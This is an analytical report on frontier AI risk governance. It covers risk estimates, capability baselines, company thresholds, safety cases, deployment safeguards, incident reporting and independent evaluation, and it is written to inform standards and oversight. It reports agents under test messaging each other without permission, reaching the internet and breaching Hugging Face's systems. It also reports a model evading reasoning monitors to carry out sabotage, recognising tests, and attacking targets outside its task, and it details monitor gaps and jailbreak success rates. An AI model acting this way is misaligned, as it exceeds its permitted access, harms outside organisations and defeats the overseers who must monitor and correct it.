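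Ziosi and colleagues worked from published documents, and the companies may do more in private. Several of the researchers also work for standards organisations, which may lead them to favour formal methods. In May, after their comparison, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI describes its approach there as informed by risk management standards, including ISO 42001, but a company that follows that standard still has to decide how much biological risk is acceptable.

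### What a likelihood estimate needs

A small example shows why developers find the step from ability to risk so hard. All of its figures are invented.

Suppose that 50 groups a year try to carry out a certain kind of biological attack and that 1% of them succeed, which makes 0.5 successful attacks a year. With help from a new model and no safeguards, 3% would succeed, or 1.5 a year. The model would therefore add one successful attack a year. The developer adds safeguards that stop some share of this added risk:

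Extra successes a year = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × (1 − share stopped)

If the safeguards stop 90% of the added risk, the model causes 0.1 extra successes a year, or one every ten years. If they stop 70%, it causes 0.3, or about one every three years. A fall from 90% to 70% triples the added harm because three times as much risk gets past the safeguards.

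A capability test provides few of the inputs to this calculation. The number of attempts depends on people's intentions, so the best evidence for it probably comes from intelligence agencies and the police. The model might also change that number. If it led another 50 equally able groups to try, there would be 100 attempts a year with a success rate of 1.2%, even with the better safeguards. That makes 1.2 successes a year, which is 0.7 more than before the model existed. This increase is seven times the original estimate.

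An uplift trial gives some evidence about the success rates, but it could hardly measure rates this low. The organisers would need about 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling 1% from 3% at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to assume that success in a safe imitation of the task predicts success in a real attack. The developer can hire experts to attack the safeguards, but it still has to guess how persistent real attackers would be and whether they would switch to another company's model. The calculation also leaves out severity, although one successful attack might kill five people and another might kill thousands.

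The developer would also find it hard to correct its estimate later. The two levels of safeguards imply 0.6 and 0.8 successful attacks a year in total. An analyst using a one-sided test would need about a century of records to have the same 80% chance of telling those rates apart, and nothing else could change during that time.

The errors also multiply. Suppose the experts can say only that there will be 20 to 100 attempts a year, that the model adds 1 to 4 percentage points to the success rate, and that the safeguards stop 70% to 90% of the added risk. The estimate runs from 0.02 extra successful attacks a year, or one every fifty years, to 1.2 a year. The highest figure is sixty times the lowest, though none of the three ranges seems unreasonably wide.

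Other industries set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that US aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The paper cites several recent attempts to do something similar for frontier AI, including work by Caputo et al., Koessler et al., Murray et al. and Wisakanto et al. These researchers propose numerical tiers of risk, or models that trace a scenario from the AI system's ability to the eventual harm. Some of the methods come from nuclear power and aviation.

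Such models would tie a capability threshold to a particular harm, making it easier to explain where the threshold is set. The results would still be uncertain because, as the first section noted, the numbers for frontier AI often come from experts' opinions. The models seem most useful for showing which assumption matters most. In the invented example, a developer would learn to worry about new attackers at least as much as about a few points on a biology test.

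Ziosi and colleagues also describe robust decision making, a method that planners use for climate and disaster risks. The planner tests each option against many plausible futures and looks for one that does tolerably well across them. A developer could use it to compare full release, restricted release and delay without settling on a single probability. The method is largely untested for frontier AI.

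### Absolute and marginal risk

The example also shows the difference between absolute and marginal risk. With the better safeguards, the absolute risk is the total of 0.6 successful attacks a year, and the marginal risk is the 0.1 that the model adds. An absolute limit of 0.4 would prevent companies from releasing any model, even one that added no risk, because the risk without it was already above the limit. It therefore makes sense to judge a company's product by the risk it adds, as long as everyone agrees on the baseline.

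Developers don't agree on which baseline to use when judging a model's risk. They have compared their models with human performance, the tools of an earlier year, their own previous models and competitors' models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sorts these approaches into static standards, which fix the baseline at one date, and marginal assessments, in which the baseline changes with what is already available.

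A moving baseline can let risk build up unnoticed, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose the limit for each model in the example is 0.15 extra attacks a year, and each new model adds 0.1 compared with the one before. Every model passes, but after five models there are 1.0 attacks a year, twice as many as at the start. If the baseline had stayed fixed at 0.5, the second model would have failed, because the total increase would have reached 0.2.

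The Forum also sees problems with a fixed baseline, because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI and a careful developer could be at a disadvantage if its competitors kept weaker safeguards. The Forum's members have a commercial interest in the second point, but it is also a safety argument, because strict safeguards at one company may prevent very little if an attacker can get the same help from another.

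The Forum calls the choice of baseline an open question. In one approach it describes, developers commit to being at least as strict as the current ecosystem and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This might slow a race to the bottom among participating companies. But it would not fix a baseline that was already too risky, and the Forum acknowledges that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone else.

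### One risk at four companies

Besides capability thresholds, company frameworks usually contain deployment thresholds, which determine whether the risk that remains after safeguards is low enough for release. The wording of these thresholds leaves a lot of room for judgement. OpenAI considers whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon considers whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

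The table compares four companies' policies on biological weapons. The two Anthropic thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, follow the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The rest reflects the companies' policies in 2025, mostly as the Frontier Model Forum summarised them that June. Companies have since revised some of these policies.

| Company | What calls for stronger measures | Baseline | Room to adjust |
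|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. CB-2: replacing the rare experts needed for a novel one | Fixed at 2023 for the assessment before safeguards | May reconsider safeguards if a competitor passes the threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | A "high" or "critical" level of capability | Tools available in 2021 | May adjust safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model without comparable protection |
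| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" | A world without generative AI | May lower security levels if the model is much like others that are widely available and have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks |
| Meta | A "high" or "critical" risk of enabling a catastrophe in the planned form of release | Existing tools, including other frontier models | The baseline itself moves |

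Suppose a new model gives a novice about as much help making a known weapon as an unprotected model that anyone can already download. At Anthropic, it would reach CB-1 and need the matching safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably also count the help as an increase, because their baselines exclude recent AI models, but both could consider what was already available when choosing protections. Meta might not count the model as enabling anything new, and could then release it without special measures.

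Meta assesses a model's risk under the planned form of release, so the same model could pass as a closed service but fail as a free download.

For any adjustment, OpenAI requires itself to rigorously confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic's policy similarly committed it to stay more conservative than the other developer and to argue for regulation. These conditions limit how far the companies can relax their safeguards in response to competitors. Still, a regulator who learned only that a model was "below threshold" would need to ask which company had assessed it and which other models were on the market at the time.

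### How Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, contains several judgements of risk based on quite different kinds of evidence.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It had concluded three weeks earlier that Mythos 5.1 had them, and Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across its chemical and biological tests. This judgement does not need very strong evidence, because if Anthropic is wrong, it has put safeguards on a model that did not need them, and those safeguards will block some biologists' legitimate questions.

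The next step is to judge whether the safeguards work. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which Anthropic offers for general use. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. If all the removed blocks had been stopping harmless requests, the residual risk is unchanged, but the 85% figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests now get through.

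Anthropic also concludes that Opus 5.5 does not have CB-2 capabilities. A mistake here would be more serious, because the model might be released with too little protection. The evidence is again mostly a comparison, this time with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 did not improve on "several of the weaknesses" that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model, and the company believes these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can substitute for scarce experts. The word "several" leaves open whether it improved on others.

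Anthropic had some doubt about Mythos 5.1, which therefore carries over to Opus 5.5. It used human-run and automated tests, including tasks in designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered viral shells would package correctly, and held its conclusion on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company had also updated its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons since the previous such report, so "not reached" may mean slightly different things in documents from different months.

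Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had used a similar comparison in July, relying partly on the finding that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to count a model as below a threshold if it was about as capable as another model below it. But he complained that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated", meaning that models had reached the top of the scale, and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". Comparisons based on saturated tests are unreliable because such tests cannot show that a new model is more capable than the last.

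For AI research and development, Anthropic relies partly on internal evidence. It reports that Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace its scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Outsiders cannot easily repeat those measurements. METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten business days, and Anthropic describes the findings from external testing as consistent with its own. But METR did not aim to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and it did not assess the model's alignment (roughly, whether its goals and conduct match what its developers intend).

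With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low". It had rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, and an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 had argued that the risk of sabotage by the model was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The change did not require a capability test result to cross a threshold.

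Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 then got the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to get around its containment limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Anthropic nevertheless kept the rating at "low", which seems right. If the company learned from the incidents that it understood its models less well than it had thought, better scores on its own tests should not fully restore its confidence.

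### Safety cases

The "low" rating depends on a long argument in the August risk report, which resembles a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is one way to do so.

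A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model does not pose an unacceptable risk". The developer divides the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A reader who disagrees can then point to the claim or evidence they dispute. This is harder with a system card organised as a series of test results, because the reader has to work out which results the conclusion depends on.

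In its risk report, Anthropic makes eight main claims about misalignment. Among other things, it claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its protections would prevent a catastrophe. Its case that this risk is low therefore depends mostly on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

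The wording makes it hard to tell how reassured to be. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, to use invented figures again, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is at most 0.4%. Another reader might take the same words to mean 5% and 50%, which raises the limit to 2.5%, about six times as high. Both readings are reasonable, and a regulator might well accept one figure and reject the other.

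Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four smaller claims. In each, it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The claims draw on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are largely independent, but these may not be. If models often recognise when they are being tested, the current alignment tests are less reliable, and so is much of what Anthropic learned from testing earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

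A standard could require developers to present their reasoning in this form without fixing the thresholds, which might suit a field where the tests change every few months. But it would have to require more than a persuasive document, because the developer writes the case and usually wants to release the model. For each main claim, the developer could give a range of probabilities, name the other claims that would fail with it, and state in advance what evidence would lead it to withdraw the claim. Several of Anthropic's claims also depend on protections such as monitoring and sandboxing, which restricts what a model can reach, so the argument can weaken after release even if the model doesn't change.

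## Deployment safeguards and incident reports

Safeguards protect people only if the developer keeps them working after release, so a standard needs to cover how companies deploy models as well as how they test them. One example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The company rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached, and published a good deal about how it handled the launch.

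Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that it was pausing internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later.

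The evidence for the rating was mixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its own experts supervised tests in which Astra compromised a well-protected browser and operating system. Irregular, an outside evaluator, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the higher rating, which required stronger safeguards.

### Staged release and restricted access

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and widens access as it learns more about the model. OpenAI started with its own staff for Astra, which had to pass alignment tests before anyone could use it internally. Its use was then restricted for a period before more employees could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of external testers, then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

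A standard that only required "staged release" would achieve little, because almost any launch could fit that description. A checkable standard would require the developer to write down, before the first stage, who gets access at each stage, what results would allow the next stage to begin and who makes that decision. The developer could then show an auditor the dated plan, the decision records and the safeguards that were active at each stage.

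The stages also need to last long enough for people to learn from them. OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of release, so the public could not examine the full evidence beforehand. OpenAI clarified the card's alignment section six days later and has since corrected some health scores, listing each change in a log. A standard could require such a log, and perhaps a minimum interval between publishing a system card and general release.

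Developers can restrict access so that different users get different functions of the same model. OpenAI tested Astra on tasks that required a working demonstration of a security flaw. The model completed 2.4% of them with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. On a separate set of advanced cyber requests, it fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue access. These are the company's own figures, but an outside tester could repeat the method. A standard could require developers to run the same dangerous tasks at every access level and could cap the completion rate for ordinary users.

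The restriction is only as effective as the checks on who gets access. OpenAI's threat model includes criminals who take over a trusted user's account. Individual members who don't turn on extra account security get only standard access. An auditor would therefore want to see a sample of the applications the company accepted and refused, and a record of the accounts it removed.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task running through a customer's own software stops.

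### Testing the safeguards before launch

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI built the set from attacks designed to beat earlier models, although half of the attacks came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. A persistent attacker could still often succeed. If every attempt had the same independent 8.5% chance of success, someone with ten different prompts would get at least one past Astra about 59% of the time.

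That figure covers the model without OpenAI's filters, so tests of the complete system matter more. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked Astra with its safeguards on and could see which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing time on specialised chips), an amount few outside testers could afford.

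A checkable requirement would have the developer specify the type of attacker it is testing against, test the system in the form customers will use, decide beforehand which results would block the launch, and repeat every successful attack after each fix. The evidence would include the hours spent, the number of attempts, the criteria for success, and a log of each jailbreak and its fix. A report of "no jailbreaks found" means little without the hours, attempts and criteria. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which could help a standards committee define which results should block a launch.

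Developers should report how often their safeguards block harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a standard that counted only blocked harmful requests would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. When SecureBio tested Astra's biological safeguards, they blocked 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought should be refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

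### Monitoring, pausing and withdrawal

OpenAI runs two kinds of monitor on Astra. One looks for users trying to misuse the model. The other checks the model's reasoning traces and actions for signs that the model is doing something the user didn't ask for, and can pause or end the session.

OpenAI discloses three gaps in the second monitor. The monitor does not cover one of the interfaces through which customers connect their software to Astra. On another, some requests carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor can send an alert but cannot link the requests or pause the conversation. It also runs while the model is working, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes.

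Astra also has more control over its reasoning traces than earlier models had, which is a more serious problem. When OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, Astra followed them in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, on traces of similar length. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, the model could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. If a standard only required companies to monitor reasoning traces, a company could keep complying while its monitoring became less useful.

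A better rule would require developers to measure their monitor's detection rate for every new model. Testers could plant examples of bad behaviour, including some that the model tries to hide, and count how many the monitor catches. Developers would also report what share of use the monitor covers, how often it raises false alarms and how long it takes to stop bad behaviour.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system OpenAI uses to monitor internal training and testing, which aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring raises a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A standards committee could adopt something close to this rule, because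 it sets a deadline and makes stopping the default. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 covered only part of its work. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Smaller work continued, and other projects restarted one at a time as they met the new security requirements.

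Still, this is a good model for a checkable rule because it has a named trigger, a defined set of work that must stop, and conditions for restarting. The company could show a register of what it paused and restarted, with dates and the name of the person who approved each restart.

A rule for withdrawing a public model needs more thought, since customers may depend on the model. The trigger might be a jailbreak that works across many dangerous requests and cannot be fixed within a set time. The developer could switch off the affected function and withdraw the whole model only if that failed. Neither step would work on copies that people have already downloaded, so a developer would need stronger evidence of safety before releasing a model for download.

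### When a model under test reaches real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a timeline of the breach and of what the company had noticed beforehand.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents without permission |
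| Late May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; a team at OpenAI notices both kinds of behaviour |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its own agents to the intrusion |
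| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

OpenAI disclosed its role ten days after the agents got in and about eight weeks after its staff first saw warning signs. By then, Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

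In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) described its findings as preliminary and the test environment as highly isolated. A week later, the company added that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other evaluations. The August report showed that the trouble had started in May. Axios concluded from that report that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

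A reporting rule could allow for this by requiring two reports. The developer would send the first as soon as it had good reason to think its model was responsible, starting with the affected company. The second would follow the investigation and state when someone at the developer first noticed a related problem. OpenAI took 36 days to get from the first to the second.

At first, only the developer can supply much of this evidence. Hugging Face could see an intruder, but OpenAI had the model, the task and the reasoning traces. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May and June were outside the scope of their 91-page report.

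There were other cases in 2026. Models under test also reached the systems of three organisations in Anthropic's evaluations, and the Australian Medicare portal.

### Safety requirements for the tests themselves

The Hugging Face breach happened during a safety evaluation for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards, as good elicitation requires. OpenAI believes the safeguards it used on public models at the time would have prevented the incident. Testing more thoroughly for dangerous abilities can make the test itself more dangerous, so a testing standard needs rules on containment as well as accuracy.

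OpenAI's response suggests what some of those rules might be. Its new controls are meant to prevent any single compromised component from giving a model access to the internet or other internal networks. The company had not previously monitored every test in which a model used tools. It now requires this for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor could check both measures by inspecting the network settings, trying to break out of the environment and reading the monitoring logs.

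The choice of tasks also matters. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier actions the longer they worked. A standard could require testers to limit the effort a model spends on a task and to give the model an acceptable way to report that it cannot finish.

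Some useful tests need internet access, so a complete ban, though simpler, would rule them out. OpenAI gave Astra web access when its experts tested the model against the browser and operating system, and the experts supervised the work for safety. The version of the July benchmark that OpenAI now uses runs entirely offline. A sensible rule might make offline testing the default and require a written reason and live supervision for exceptions. It should also apply to outside evaluators, since they may run the same models with fewer security staff. OpenAI has promised to recommend controls to them.

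Developers can also turn an incident into a test for later models. OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but Astra also seems to recognise tests more often. In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, its reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

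### What developers tell one another

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three categories: flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or evaluations. This restriction should make companies more willing to tell their competitors about a weakness.

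The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The exchanges are confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. The update does not give the number of exchanges or an example of a flaw that a company fixed as a result. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found the details of implementation and use unclear, and the update only partly clarifies them.

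The agreement began with the Forum's six members, so a company like Hugging Face would not have received a warning through it. The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with other frontier developers and explore it with governments.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published in May, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange that helps everyone prevent problems. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually required by a law or agreement. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering. The Forum presented the same scheme two days later at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, according to the slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting,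 and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

The Forum would also separate reportable incidents from near misses and early signs of trouble, which it thinks companies should generally share through voluntary channels. It worries that authorities who receive a report of every anomaly will overlook the serious ones. That concern is reasonable, but OpenAI's observations in May, which were the best chance to prevent what happened in July, would probably have counted as early signs because no outside company had yet suffered a breach. OpenAI would then have had no duty to report them.

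A standard could instead classify incidents by the boundary that the model crossed:

- If the safeguards stop the model, the developer records the attempt and lets auditors inspect the record.
- If the model leaves its permitted environment but does not enter anyone else's private systems, the developer sends a confidential report to a safety institute.
- If the model enters someone else's system without permission, the developer tells the owner at once, then the authorities, and publishes an account later.

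Under this scheme, the unauthorised internet access in May would have led to a confidential report more than six weeks before the breach.

### Confidentiality and publication

The Forum argues for confidentiality mainly on grounds of trust, since companies will share less if they expect a disclosure to bring a penalty, a lawsuit or an advantage for a competitor. It therefore warns against a sharing scheme that automatically triggers a duty to report. Some details are also dangerous to publish, at least until the affected companies have fixed the flaws. Early reports may be wrong, so the Forum wants deadlines that leave time for proper analysis.

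Publishing incident reports gives many people outside these companies information they need. Smaller developers and outside testers may be able to avoid the same mistake, and standards writers can set requirements for failures they would not otherwise know about. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that audits and other checks before release may not prevent every incident, and that reports after release can uncover new risks. Publication also lets outsiders judge whether a company acted promptly. The Forum wants companies that would be required to report incidents to help define which ones count, although these companies have an interest in a narrow definition.

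Developers can avoid much of this conflict by deciding separately which details to publish. They should keep private any description of how to exploit an unfixed flaw. But they can publish the dates, the safeguard that failed, the number of outsiders affected and how long they took to notice, as OpenAI did in its August account. These details would rarely help an attacker, and fear of embarrassment is a weak reason to withhold them.

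Near misses are harder to learn about than actual incidents, because companies can easily keep them secret and may stop looking for them if every discovery brings bad publicity. A safety institute could collect reports in confidence and publish the patterns without naming anyone. Because so few companies build frontier models, readers might often guess which one was involved, so the institute may have to wait until it can combine several cases.

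## Independent checks on developers' evidence

A developer usually writes and runs the tests behind its safety claims and decides what to publish, so outsiders have to trust its honesty and competence. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence warned of biased results when "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

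Even honest companies need outside checks, because a safety team that failed to think of an attack when it designed the safeguards will probably leave the same attack out of its tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for using outside assessors.

Outsiders currently check developers' evidence in four ways:

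- In government testing, a safety institute tests the model, usually under a voluntary agreement.
- In third-party evaluation, a private organisation outside the developer does the testing.
- In an audit of practices, an outside body compares the developer's procedures and claims with internal evidence and stated criteria.
- In cross-developer testing, one company runs its own tests on another company's models.

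A thorough check requires access to both the model and the company's documents. Reviewers need the model because they are unlikely to discover a new jailbreak from documents alone, and they need the documents to find out whether the company ignored a recent alarm.

### Government testing

In August 2024, the US institute now called CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that give it access to major new models before and after release. UK AISI has similar voluntary arrangements. The institutes use their own tests and are funded by governments, so a company cannot threaten to withhold a fee. They may also know things the companies do not. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessment may be especially helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack data or expertise.

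The institutes have sometimes had deep access. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given UK AISI prototypes of its biological safeguards and versions of its models that lacked the usual refusals. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, some of which led to engineering fixes or new training for the filters.

CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over the systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported that it restructured its safeguards because government testers had found a general-purpose jailbreak.

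These accounts come from the companies, which have good reason to publicise flaws they have already fixed. They still show that government testers found problems the companies' own staff had missed.

UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A test with the filters on might have hidden this tendency. The institute published the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model.

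The arrangements are voluntary, so an institute that finds a serious flaw has to persuade the company to act on it.

### Tests by a competitor

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own alignment tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some of the safeguards around the models for the tests. Each company chose which tests to run and published its findings that August.

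Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests, so they made few false statements but were less useful.

A competitor testing another company's models has staff and computing power that few non-profits can match, and little commercial reason to overlook a flaw. It might still be lenient if it expects the other company to test its models next. Comparing the two companies' models can also be unfair, because the competitor has probably already used its own tests to find and correct faults in its own models.

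All the models in this exercise were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release. Testing before release would require a developer to show a competitor its newest work. The companies could exchange tests instead of models, but each developer would then be testing its own models again.

### Short visits by outside evaluators

Third-party evaluators have often had only brief access to a nearly finished model. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 through the interface that customers use and accepted no payment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR could therefore refuse changes it thought misleading, but readers cannot see what Anthropic changed.

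SecureBio had even less time with Astra. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give it five business days before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and got only four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

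*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that more time might not help an evaluator who sees only the finished model. Tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an evaluator cannot learn by questioning the model.

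An investigation inside the company can also be rushed. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research initially had two days at OpenAI's offices to examine the Hugging Face breach, and later visits brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' findings often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

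### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 came closer to an audit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses one section of the company's August report, on the risk that AI will take over AI research. METR's researchers read a private version of the report and other internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and had access to information on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff.

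METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that she concluded, from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

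A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that share very uncertain.

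Anthropic had published a lower figure of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae, METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Correcting the figure required evidence from those unreleased models.

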